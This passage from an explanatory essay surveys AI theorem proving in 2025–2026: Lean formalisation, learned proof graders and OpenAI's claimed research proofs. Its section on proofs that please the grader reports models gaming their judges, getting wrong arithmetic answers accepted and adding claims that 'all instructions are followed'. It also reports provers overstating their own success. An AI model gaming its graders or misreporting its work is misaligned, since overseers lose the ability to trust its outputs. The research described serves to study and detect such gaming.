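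Worst-case results like this are common and often have little bearing on ordinary cases. No program can decide which statements have proofs, yet AI systems prove new theorems in Lean. Similarly, the ambiguity theorem rules out a perfect translator but doesn't establish how often a good one will mistranslate an ordinary paper. Nor does it explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches. Anyone who compares the two texts can see the difference between *m* + 4 and *m* + 5, and GPT-6 Astra found it in under four minutes when Bastounis and colleagues told it where to look.

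### Formalising proofs that people already have

Autoformalisation has been most convincing when specialists already trusted the written proof. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved which packing of equal balls is densest in eight dimensions, and she and four colleagues soon did the same for 24 dimensions. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., translated both proofs into Lean. Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that* dates the formalisation of Viazovska's proof to February 2026.

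Sidharth Hariharan and others had been working on the eight-dimensional proof by hand for about two years, and had set part of it aside for a student's thesis. Math, Inc. sent them some partial results in autumn 2025, then did not contact them again until the whole proof was done. For 24 dimensions, the company gave Gauss only the paper, and Gauss produced around 120,000 lines of Lean. The company's systems can correct minor errors in papers as they translate them. This helps the authors, but it is another way for the Lean proof to differ from the published one.

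A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded with a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a map of the theorem statements so that each agent could see what to prove next. In *FLT*, on his blog Xena, Buzzard notes that the proof follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument. Buzzard had been formalising a more modern proof himself.

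The final statement is unusually easy to audit because Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. It fits on a line and avoids Lean's traps with subtraction and division. Mathlib already contained a version, and a comparator confirmed that Claude's theorem matched it and used only the three standard axioms. If an agent had wrongly defined an advanced concept used along the way, the proof might have failed, but the error could not have changed the statement being proved.

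The intermediate definitions do matter to anyone who wants to reuse them, because a wrong definition in a shared library would affect every theorem that used it. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalisations are now robust enough to build on, and this proof is evidence for that, since its later parts rest on its earlier ones. But Anthropic says that the code, which includes about 29,500 theorems and 533,000 supporting lemmas, is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

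Most research problems have no reference statement to compare with, so people have to read the new statement and every definition it depends on. As with program specifications, they can try known examples or have a prover attempt a refutation. They can also check a new definition by proving a few familiar facts about it. If a prover settles a famous conjecture in a few minutes, the formal statement is probably missing a condition. Some problems have no formal statement to check yet. In late 2025, Buzzard pointed out in Nguyễn's thread that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, could not yet be stated in Mathlib. The conjecture equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, and neither was defined in Mathlib.

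## Training models to grade proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language, which a kernel cannot check directly. Training a model to write such proofs requires marking many thousands of attempts, far more than human readers could manage. Since 2025, several developers have used a learned grader, a second language model that reads a proof and gives it a mark.

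### Why a correct answer is a poor reward

An answer key can't grade a proof of a given statement, because there is no final answer to compare. When a problem does have a final answer, a model can find it without proving that it is correct. Suppose the problem asks for the largest value of *x*(10 − *x*) over all real numbers *x*. A model that tries only whole numbers will find the right answer, 25 at *x* = 5, but it won't have ruled out a larger value between whole numbers. Writing the expression as 25 − (*x* − 5)² does rule that out, yet an answer key gives both attempts full marks.

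Models trained on final answers can be much worse at writing proofs than at finding answers. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model from Alibaba, scored 55.8% on olympiad problems with short answers but only 20.4% on a set that asks for proofs. The problems differ, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. A member of the team who read the model's proofs found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, and blamed the emphasis on final answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that such models also often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws when asked to judge them.

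### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade and prove

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built the most fully described example of a system trained with a learned grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts marked a sample of these, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's mark without seeing a reference solution. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's.

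A grader can earn this reward in full without finding a proof's real errors. If a proof deserves 0 because of an error in its seventh step, a grader that invents an error in the third step and gives 0 still earns the full reward. The researchers had experts rate the grader's reports, then trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those ratings by checking whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the mark. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the marks, though the researchers used the meta-verifier itself to measure quality.

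They then trained a prover, which writes a proof and an assessment of it. If both are in the required format, the reward is

0.76 × (grader's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the prover's own mark) × (quality of its assessment).

With a perfect quality rating, the formula gives these rewards:

| Grader's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
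| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that has failed therefore earns more by admitting it, but the formula doesn't reward it for expressing doubt. If a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, a prover that claims a score of 1 earns an average of 0.144 from the second term, while one that claims 0.5 earns 0.12. Penalising the square of the error would have made 0.5 the better claim.

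As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. The researchers therefore ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times. If enough of the reports giving the lowest mark held up, the proof received that mark. If none of the reported faults held up, it received a mark of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking completely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

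Repeated checking can compensate for a weak grader. If one run has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, 64 independent runs have only about a 0.1% chance of all missing it. But if the grader can't work out why a step is wrong, every run may miss it.

For its hardest tests, the system kept a pool of proofs and revised the best ones using the grader's criticism, stopping when a proof passed 64 checks in a row or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked these proofs for the team's own evaluation, not for the competitions. For some other results, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the marks came from DeepSeek's own grader, which could favour a model trained to satisfy it.

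### Rubrics as rewards

A *rubric* is a marking scheme for one problem, and it makes the grader's job easier. For QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, Qu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a rubric for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems. One rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats, and it lists claims that earn nothing. A partial proof can therefore earn more than one that makes no progress, which addresses Keles's complaint that a pass or fail gives a model little to learn from.

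QED-Nano was first trained to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained with rewards from a small grader that marked its proofs against rubrics. On the ProofBench problem set, imitation raised its score from 19.5% to 33.3%, and the rewards raised it to 44.9%. On IMO-ProofBench, imitation raised the score from 20.4% to 39.5%, and the rewards added only half a point. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training rubrics and also marked both tests.

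Graders can also learn bad habits in training. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that training a grader on whether its verdicts are correct can reinforce poor reasoning. Before such a grader collapses, it begins to repeat phrases, interrupt itself and give abrupt verdicts, some of which are still correct. Adding a second model that penalised this kind of writing kept the training stable for more than 300 steps. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that reward training made a grader better at judging proofs and less sensitive to the wording of its instructions. But on problems with final answers, the training did not make the solutions it accepted any more likely to be correct, which may mean that the grader learned the marking conventions better than the mathematics.

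### How often graders agree with people

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared grades from three inexpensive models with those from human graders on 1,000 attempted olympiad proofs. Each model was also given a reference solution. A proof passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's published precision and recall.

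| Grader | Agreement with people | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 16% | 9% |
| All three must accept | 87.9% | 7% | 22% |

A grader that rejected every proof would agree with people 65.9% of the time, so these agreement rates are less impressive than they look. Larger models didn't clearly do better. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with people 85.5% of the time and cost about 100 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B. Much of the graders' accuracy probably comes from having a reference solution. Grayzel cites research in which cheap graders without a reference solution were about 10 points less accurate than the leading models, and he makes no claim about grading without one.

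In a collection where a third of the proofs were right, about one in seven of the proofs that all three models accepted were wrong. If only 1% were right and the error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten accepted proofs would be wrong.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) tested a grader on 600 items from university-level subjects. Human annotators accepted 91.3% of proofs when all eight runs of the grader found no error, but only 68.4% when one run disagreed. False acceptances ranged from 6.8% in analysis to 11.4% in differential geometry. There is less evidence on research-level proofs. *QED* (2026) reports that domain experts accepted all 17 proofs that its model verifier had passed, but with so few cases the true error rate could still be above 10%.

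### When a model can learn from its own marking

A model can improve by grading its own work only if it judges solutions better than it produces them. To measure this, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) has a model make several attempts and a verifier choose one. The *generation–verification gap* is positive if the chosen attempt is correct more often than a single random attempt. *Mind the Gap* (2024) gives a more general definition and points out that a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point this way. Such a model's remaining mistakes are also likely to be subtle, so finding them may take a very strong verifier.

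The verifier doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it is more likely to accept a correct attempt than a wrong one. Rad and colleagues found the same condition for training with an imperfect checker.

Self-grading can fail this condition because the same misunderstanding affects both the writing and the grading. A model that treats every continuous function as differentiable will make this mistake in its proofs and miss it when grading them. Training on those grades will make the mistake more common. Majority voting has the same weakness. On a yes-or-no question, taking the majority of three independent answers raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, but if the model starts at 40%, its accuracy drops to 35.2%.

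Before special training, DeepSeek's prover tended to claim success when it had to write and assess a proof in one response, even if the separate grader easily found flaws. After training, the prover's marks for its own proofs were useful for choosing among 32 attempts at each problem on the 2024 IMO shortlist, and the chosen proofs scored well above the average. However, DeepSeek's grader gave those scores, so they can't reveal mistakes that the prover and the grader share.

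### Proofs that please the grader

Grayzel's figures come from proofs that no system had optimised to score well with his graders. Wan and colleagues point out, in the context of robotics, that agreement on such material doesn't show that a verifier is safe to use as a reward, because training pushes a model towards whatever the verifier wrongly scores highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Averaging many grading runs reduces the noise but leaves the bias, which a model can learn to exploit.

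In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school arithmetic problems and rewarded them when a fixed language model judged their answers correct. The judge didn't see the right answers. With the judge that was easiest to fool, the share of test answers it accepted rose from 62% to 100% in 150 training steps, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 2%. With the best of his main judges, which had 7 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

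The wrong answers often looked reasonable. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

As a control, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger of his two models gained about 5 points, so the judge was the problem for that model. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even with true answers. Better judges were harder to fool, but none of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised accuracy by more than 4 points.

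Models can exploit rubrics too. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a paper on instruction following, a model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. Adding two criteria to the rubric stopped this. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded responses that claimed to be correct, telling the grader not to give credit for the claim alone. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The evidence about proofs is more reassuring, but also weaker. A member of Qu and colleagues' team compared a sample of QED-Nano's proofs with Gemini 3 Pro's marks and found no clear sign that QED-Nano was exploiting the grader. The team member and Gemini disagreed substantially about one proof, a long calculation with an algebraic error and too many gaps. Other models had often tried similar approaches to that problem, so the team doubts that QED-Nano had learned to exploit the grader.

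The 2026 IMO provided a more independent test. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, entered a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. One version of the model had been trained to write proofs using rewards based on DeepSeek's method, without the part that rewards honest self-assessment. For each problem, the system wrote 384 proofs, checked each one 16 times and revised the best until one passed all 16 checks or the rounds ran out.

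The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems. The system's own grader and a separate jury of models had each estimated about 32 points. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". Wan and colleagues sensibly recommend scoring a trained system with verifiers it has never seen, but the independent models here made the same mistake as the system's own grader.

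Another remedy is to train the grader on deliberate deceptions. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier, while a helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. This protects only against tricks the sneaky prover can find, so a stronger model might still find new ones.

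### What the laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with natural-language proofs, a few months before DeepSeek described its method. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation while solving the problems. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access. Its score of 35 was OpenAI's own result, based on marking by three former IMO medallists. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the model's response to the sixth problem was that it couldn't solve it.

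OpenAI also claimed to have new techniques for "hard-to-verify tasks". A commenter in the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* questioned whether proofs belong in that category. Marking an olympiad proof is harder than checking a number, but it is easier than judging a research plan because experts have agreed standards and usually a known solution.

Neither company's result shows how it rewarded proofs during training. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that the same reinforcement learning system also produced OpenAI's general agent and its entry in a programming contest. That suggests a broad method, but it doesn't show whether a learned grader, human markers or something else scored the proofs. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues still described the training behind the gold-medal systems as "largely undisclosed". Google DeepMind's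 result shows that a natural-language system can find complex proofs. Shao and colleagues also call it an existence proof that language models can verify them, but that assumes a model did the checking.

DeepSeek released its model, grading instructions and reward formulas but not its training data, and Qu and colleagues complain that this makes the work hard to reproduce. They published the data and code for QED-Nano, and NVIDIA did the same for its IMO system. We can examine how learned graders work in these open systems, but the leading companies may use different methods.

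### Whether learned graders refute the training claim

A learned grader is a machine, so success with one doesn't refute the training claim that models improve at a task only where a machine can score their attempts. It does refute the narrower version, in which only answer keys, tests, scoring programs and kernels count. QED-Nano's improvement on ProofBench after imitation came from a learned grader's marks, and NVIDIA's system earned full marks from official graders on four new problems without using a formal checker. (NVIDIA's result is less decisive about training, because the system also relied on imitation and a very large search.)

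The broader version of the claim still holds, but it rules out much less. Wherever people can mark enough examples consistently, a developer may be able to train a grader and call the task automatically scorable. "Verifiable" then no longer separates mathematics and code from most other skilled work. The important questions are how well the grader distinguishes good work from bad and whether it still does so after a model has trained against it.

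Learned graders also still depend on human judgment. DeepSeek's automatic marking began with expert marks on proofs and on the grader's reports, and its rules reflect what those experts consider a rigorous argument. Replacing the experts in later rounds reduced the labour, but the grader still lacked the independent standard of truth that a proof assistant's kernel provides. A learned grader is therefore most useful as a reward on problems where people could still mark the proofs if they had the time.

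## What AI systems have proved without a formal checker guiding the search

The search claim is that a system needs an automatic check while it looks for a solution to a new problem. Open problems test this claim better than competition problems, which have known solutions. The unit-distance refutation of May 2026 was already evidence against the claim. Between February and October, OpenAI put forward several hundred more research-level proofs. According to its accounts of how it found them, it used Lean only after it had an argument, or not at all.

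### First Proof

First Proof is a set of ten research problems written by leading mathematicians who had already solved them. Each problem needs a complete argument in a specialised field, so an answer key would not help grade the attempts. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February 2026.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that five of the proofs (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. The company had at first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely to be correct too, but after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it conceded that the proof was wrong. Experts were still reviewing several of the others. Six proofs is a tiny sample, but the one failure suggests that OpenAI's confidence was a poor substitute for checking the proofs.

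OpenAI mentions no formal check on these proofs. People checked them, and the researchers also passed arguments back and forth between their model and ChatGPT, partly to verify them. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training. According to James R. Lee of OpenAI, it solved problems 9 and 10 first, and later versions solved at least three more. OpenAI admits that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

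The human help weakens the result, but people can compare only a handful of attempts, while FunSearch's scorer evaluates about a million. So most of the searching for these five proofs must have happened inside the model's reasoning.

### The ten results of August

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten long-standing problems, all from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean.

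A simple scoring program could not have judged most of these arguments. One of them proves that non-sofic groups exist. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as accurately as desired. Proving that a group is not sofic therefore requires ruling out accurate imitations on finite sets of every size. A program that checked all sets of up to a thousand elements could still miss an accurate imitation on a set of a million.

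Another result settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the maximum volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the maximum area is 4.5, which the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) attains. Astra's proof determines the maximum volume in every dimension.

OpenAI estimated that the "total number of tokens" behind the ten results would cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. That must mean all ten together, or about $200 each, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also gives $2,000 as the total. Willison (2026) instead understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each. On either reading, the figure covers only successes. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open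 Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but didn't say how many.

The complaints in Scientific American were about credit for earlier work, and none of the mathematicians it quotes disputes a proof. This trust comes partly from Lean. One of the ten results is about a game for two players who share entangled particles and cannot communicate. Astra proved that if they can't be sure of winning one copy of the game, their chance of winning *n* copies at once shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Henry Yuen had proved in 2016 that it shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/*n*. He presumed that Astra's proof was correct because of the Lean version, but said he didn't yet understand it. About a month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it had made little progress.

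Other models soon repeated some of the results. Levent Alpöge, who had used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, gave Fable the ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported five solutions after 24 hours. Fable found essentially the same argument as Astra only for Ehrhart's conjecture, which makes it unlikely that the solutions had leaked. thezvi quotes a report that Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had each proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. A chat session has no scoring function for the problem and no population of earlier attempts to build on, though it may be able to run code.

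These repeats were easier than the original discoveries because anyone who tried the ten problems after 1 August knew that a model could solve them. Most of the difficulty in choosing an open problem is not knowing whether a model can solve it.

### What the Navier–Stokes theorem states

The proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September was for a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are

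∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* − *ν*Δ*u* + ∇*p* = *f*,  ∇ · *u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity and *f* is an external force. The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second means that the fluid can't be compressed.

The main theorem of *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, OpenAI's paper, is that for every *ν* > 0 there is a smooth force *f*, equal to zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded stretch of time, and a flow with these properties:

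- the fluid starts at rest and obeys the equations with force *f*;
- the flow is smooth at every time before *t* = 1 and stays inside a fixed bounded region;
- its kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit;
- its greatest speed grows without bound as *t* approaches 1.

It follows that no smooth flow with bounded energy can start from rest under this force and continue for ever.

The official problem offers four statements, A to D, and asks for a proof of any one. A and B are the claims that flows with no external force always stay smooth, in infinite space and in space that repeats periodically, respectively. C and D are the claims that some flow breaks down in each of these settings when a smooth external force is allowed. OpenAI's theorem establishes C and D, which is enough to resolve the official problem. It doesn't refute A or B, because its flows have an external force. Whether a fluid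 with no force on it can break down is still an open question.

### How the construction works

Making a fluid blow up is easy if any force is allowed. One can choose any flow, substitute it into the left side of the first equation, and call the result *f*, so the equation holds automatically. But if the flow's speed becomes infinite, *f* usually does too. The difficulty is finding a flow for which the large terms cancel and leave a force that stays smooth at the moment of blow-up.

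The paper uses a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks. With time *τ* left before the blow-up, and a small fixed number *h* below 1/100, the sizes are roughly as follows:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Radius of the core | *τ*^(1/2) |
| Height of the core | *τ*^(1/2 − *h*) |
| Speed around and along the axis | *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*) |

The core's volume is proportional to its height times the square of its radius, or *τ*^(3/2 − *h*). Multiplying by the square of the speed gives a kinetic energy of about *τ*^(1/2 − 3*h*), which tends to zero. So when the remaining time falls by a factor of a million, the core becomes about a thousand times narrower and a thousand times faster, but its energy falls by somewhat less than a factor of a thousand.

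Inside the core, the leading terms balance. Far from the core, the fluid circles the axis and needs no force. Joining these two flows in the ring between them would take a force that grows without limit. The proof therefore adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses to the ring. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but the momentum they carry does not, because outward-moving fluid with extra spin and inward-moving fluid with too little spin both carry spin outwards. The pulses thus supply the needed force from within the fluid. A long series of further corrections removes the remaining errors, leaving a smooth force.

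A computer could simulate such a vortex for a while, but it couldn't follow it to infinite speed or show that every derivative of the force stays finite. Code could still test parts of the argument, for example by confirming an algebraic identity or computing the shape of the vortex numerically.

### The 88-hour search

OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and to some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups received the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that require a proof of smoothness, and others received the versions that require a disproof.

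The first success was on an easier problem. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blow-up with no external force in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex to share each group's most useful ideas with other groups. Partway through, it switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

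A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The work used about 130 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) puts it at about $15 million. Even the lower estimate is thousands of times the $200 that an average August result cost.

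People steered this search at several points, by picking the problem to concentrate on and by spreading ideas between groups. The model may also have had unintended help. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's own models, and Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised usage data had helped to improve its models. If some of their ideas reached the model this way, the proof would be a less independent discovery. The dispute has little bearing on whether a formal checker guided the search, since it concerns where the model's ideas came from and not how they were checked.

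### Whether mathematicians have accepted it

The Lean proof quickly persuaded people that the theorem was true. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it was solved. People are taking longer to accept the written proof. The Lean code, which departs from the paper in places, can't replace a close reading of the paper.

To win one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prizes, a solution must first appear in a qualifying publication, normally a respected peer-reviewed journal, according to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three members, two of them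 experts on the problem. The institute could not award a prize for this proof before late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim one.

On 21 November, Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) still described the Navier–Stokes solution as being checked, along with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge had announced the day before. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) discusses Alpöge's announcement. The Riemann claim is too new to use as evidence here.

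### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking.

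One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, but nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width next to real part 1. Mathematicians had not confirmed either claim when the manuscripts came out, and an independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release did not endorse the findings.

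The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify hypotheses and dependencies, and update a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

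Accounts of who found the sign error conflict. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's later article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026), credits outside experts. It still counts three withdrawals, and adds that OpenAI corrected errors that had invalidated the conclusions of some other manuscripts.

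OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts on the first day, 2.4% of the total. That percentage is not an estimate of the error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Some of the manuscripts are also so hard to read that errors could go unnoticed for a long time. A mathematician quoted by Information Age found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

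Counting manuscripts is also misleading because one mistake can invalidate several papers that use the same construction. Each family has about two manuscripts on average, and the three withdrawals came from a single mathematical failure.

### Results with and without Lean proofs

About 42% of the main results in the October release have Lean proofs, according to the repository. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first.

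The results without Lean proofs are probably less reliable than the collection as a whole. Suppose that 10 of every 100 main results are wrong, and that no wrong result has a Lean proof. All 10 wrong results are then among the 58 without Lean proofs, so about 17% of those 58 are wrong. A failed attempt to formalise a result is also a reason to doubt it.

It is a weak reason, though, because even a correct proof can be hard to formalise. In May, Lean's library lacked the class field theory used in the unit-distance proof, and similar gaps might explain why Buzzard found only one Lean proof among 30 manuscripts on number theory. Comparing error rates between the two groups would therefore partly compare fields of mathematics. The kinds of error also differ. A sign error can invalidate an unformalised argument, while the main risk with a Lean proof is that its formal statement doesn't match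 the manuscript's claim.

### How many problems the systems failed to solve

To judge how well a system searches, one needs to know its failures as well as its successes. OpenAI has disclosed them only in part:

| Release | Problems tried | Results put forward | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | 10 | 10 attempts, five of them thought likely to be correct | None mentioned |
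| Ten results, August | Not disclosed | 10 | All ten, afterwards |
| Navier–Stokes, September | All six open Millennium problems and some easier ones | Navier–Stokes and Euler | Navier–Stokes, in 17 hours after the search |
| Manuscripts, October | About 4,000 | 372 families | About 42% of main results |

If each family in the October release answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of them. The true success rate could be lower, since some of the proofs are wrong, or higher, since OpenAI left out results that it thought insignificant. The rate also depends on who chose the problems, because a model that writes its own questions may tend to write ones it can answer. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, and said they suspected that the model had posed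 them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of these problems because Adamczewski and Bloom chose the conjectures and fixed the budget. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. If it had used the full $300 on each one, the run would have cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per success. That is about fifty times the average for the ten August results, but much of the difference may be because the $10,000 includes the cost of failed attempts. If OpenAI had found its ten results at the same 3% success rate, it would have tried about 330 problems, which would have cost roughly $67,000 at $200 per attempt. Nobody outside the company knows the real number, and the two sets of problems may differ a lot in difficulty.

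Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The list would show whether the failures cluster in particular fields or among problems where code could not test partial results.

### Whether the searches really ran without a checker

A single proof found without an automatic check is a counterexample to the claim that an AI system needs one to search for proofs. OpenAI chose which results to report, but the number of failed attempts doesn't change this. The important question is whether any of these searches used an automatic check.

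It is impossible to tell whether a formal checker guided the search for the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI describes the formalisation as a separate stage but does not say whether any agent used Lean during the 88 hours. The agents could run code, and Lean is a programming language, so an agent might have verified a difficult lemma in Lean and built on it. Less formal tests could also have helped at many points in the 165-page proof. Trying a proposed inequality on a few thousand random inputs takes less than a second, and if it fails on one of them, the agent can discard it before building on it.

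The evidence against the search claim is stronger for results that Lean could not have fully checked or for which OpenAI describes the checks. Lean could not have checked the whole unit-distance argument in May. For First Proof, OpenAI mentions only conversations with ChatGPT and human judgment. It seems unlikely that undisclosed formal checks guided all of these searches, so the claim is very probably false if it means that a search needs a proof kernel or a scoring program for the whole problem. A weaker version, that long proofs need quick tests of their parts, is consistent with everything OpenAI has disclosed.

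If the model's own criticism counted as an automatic check, any system that rereads its work would have a checker, and no evidence could count against the claim. The Navier–Stokes agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, some of which presumably pointed out mistakes, so they would have a checker too.

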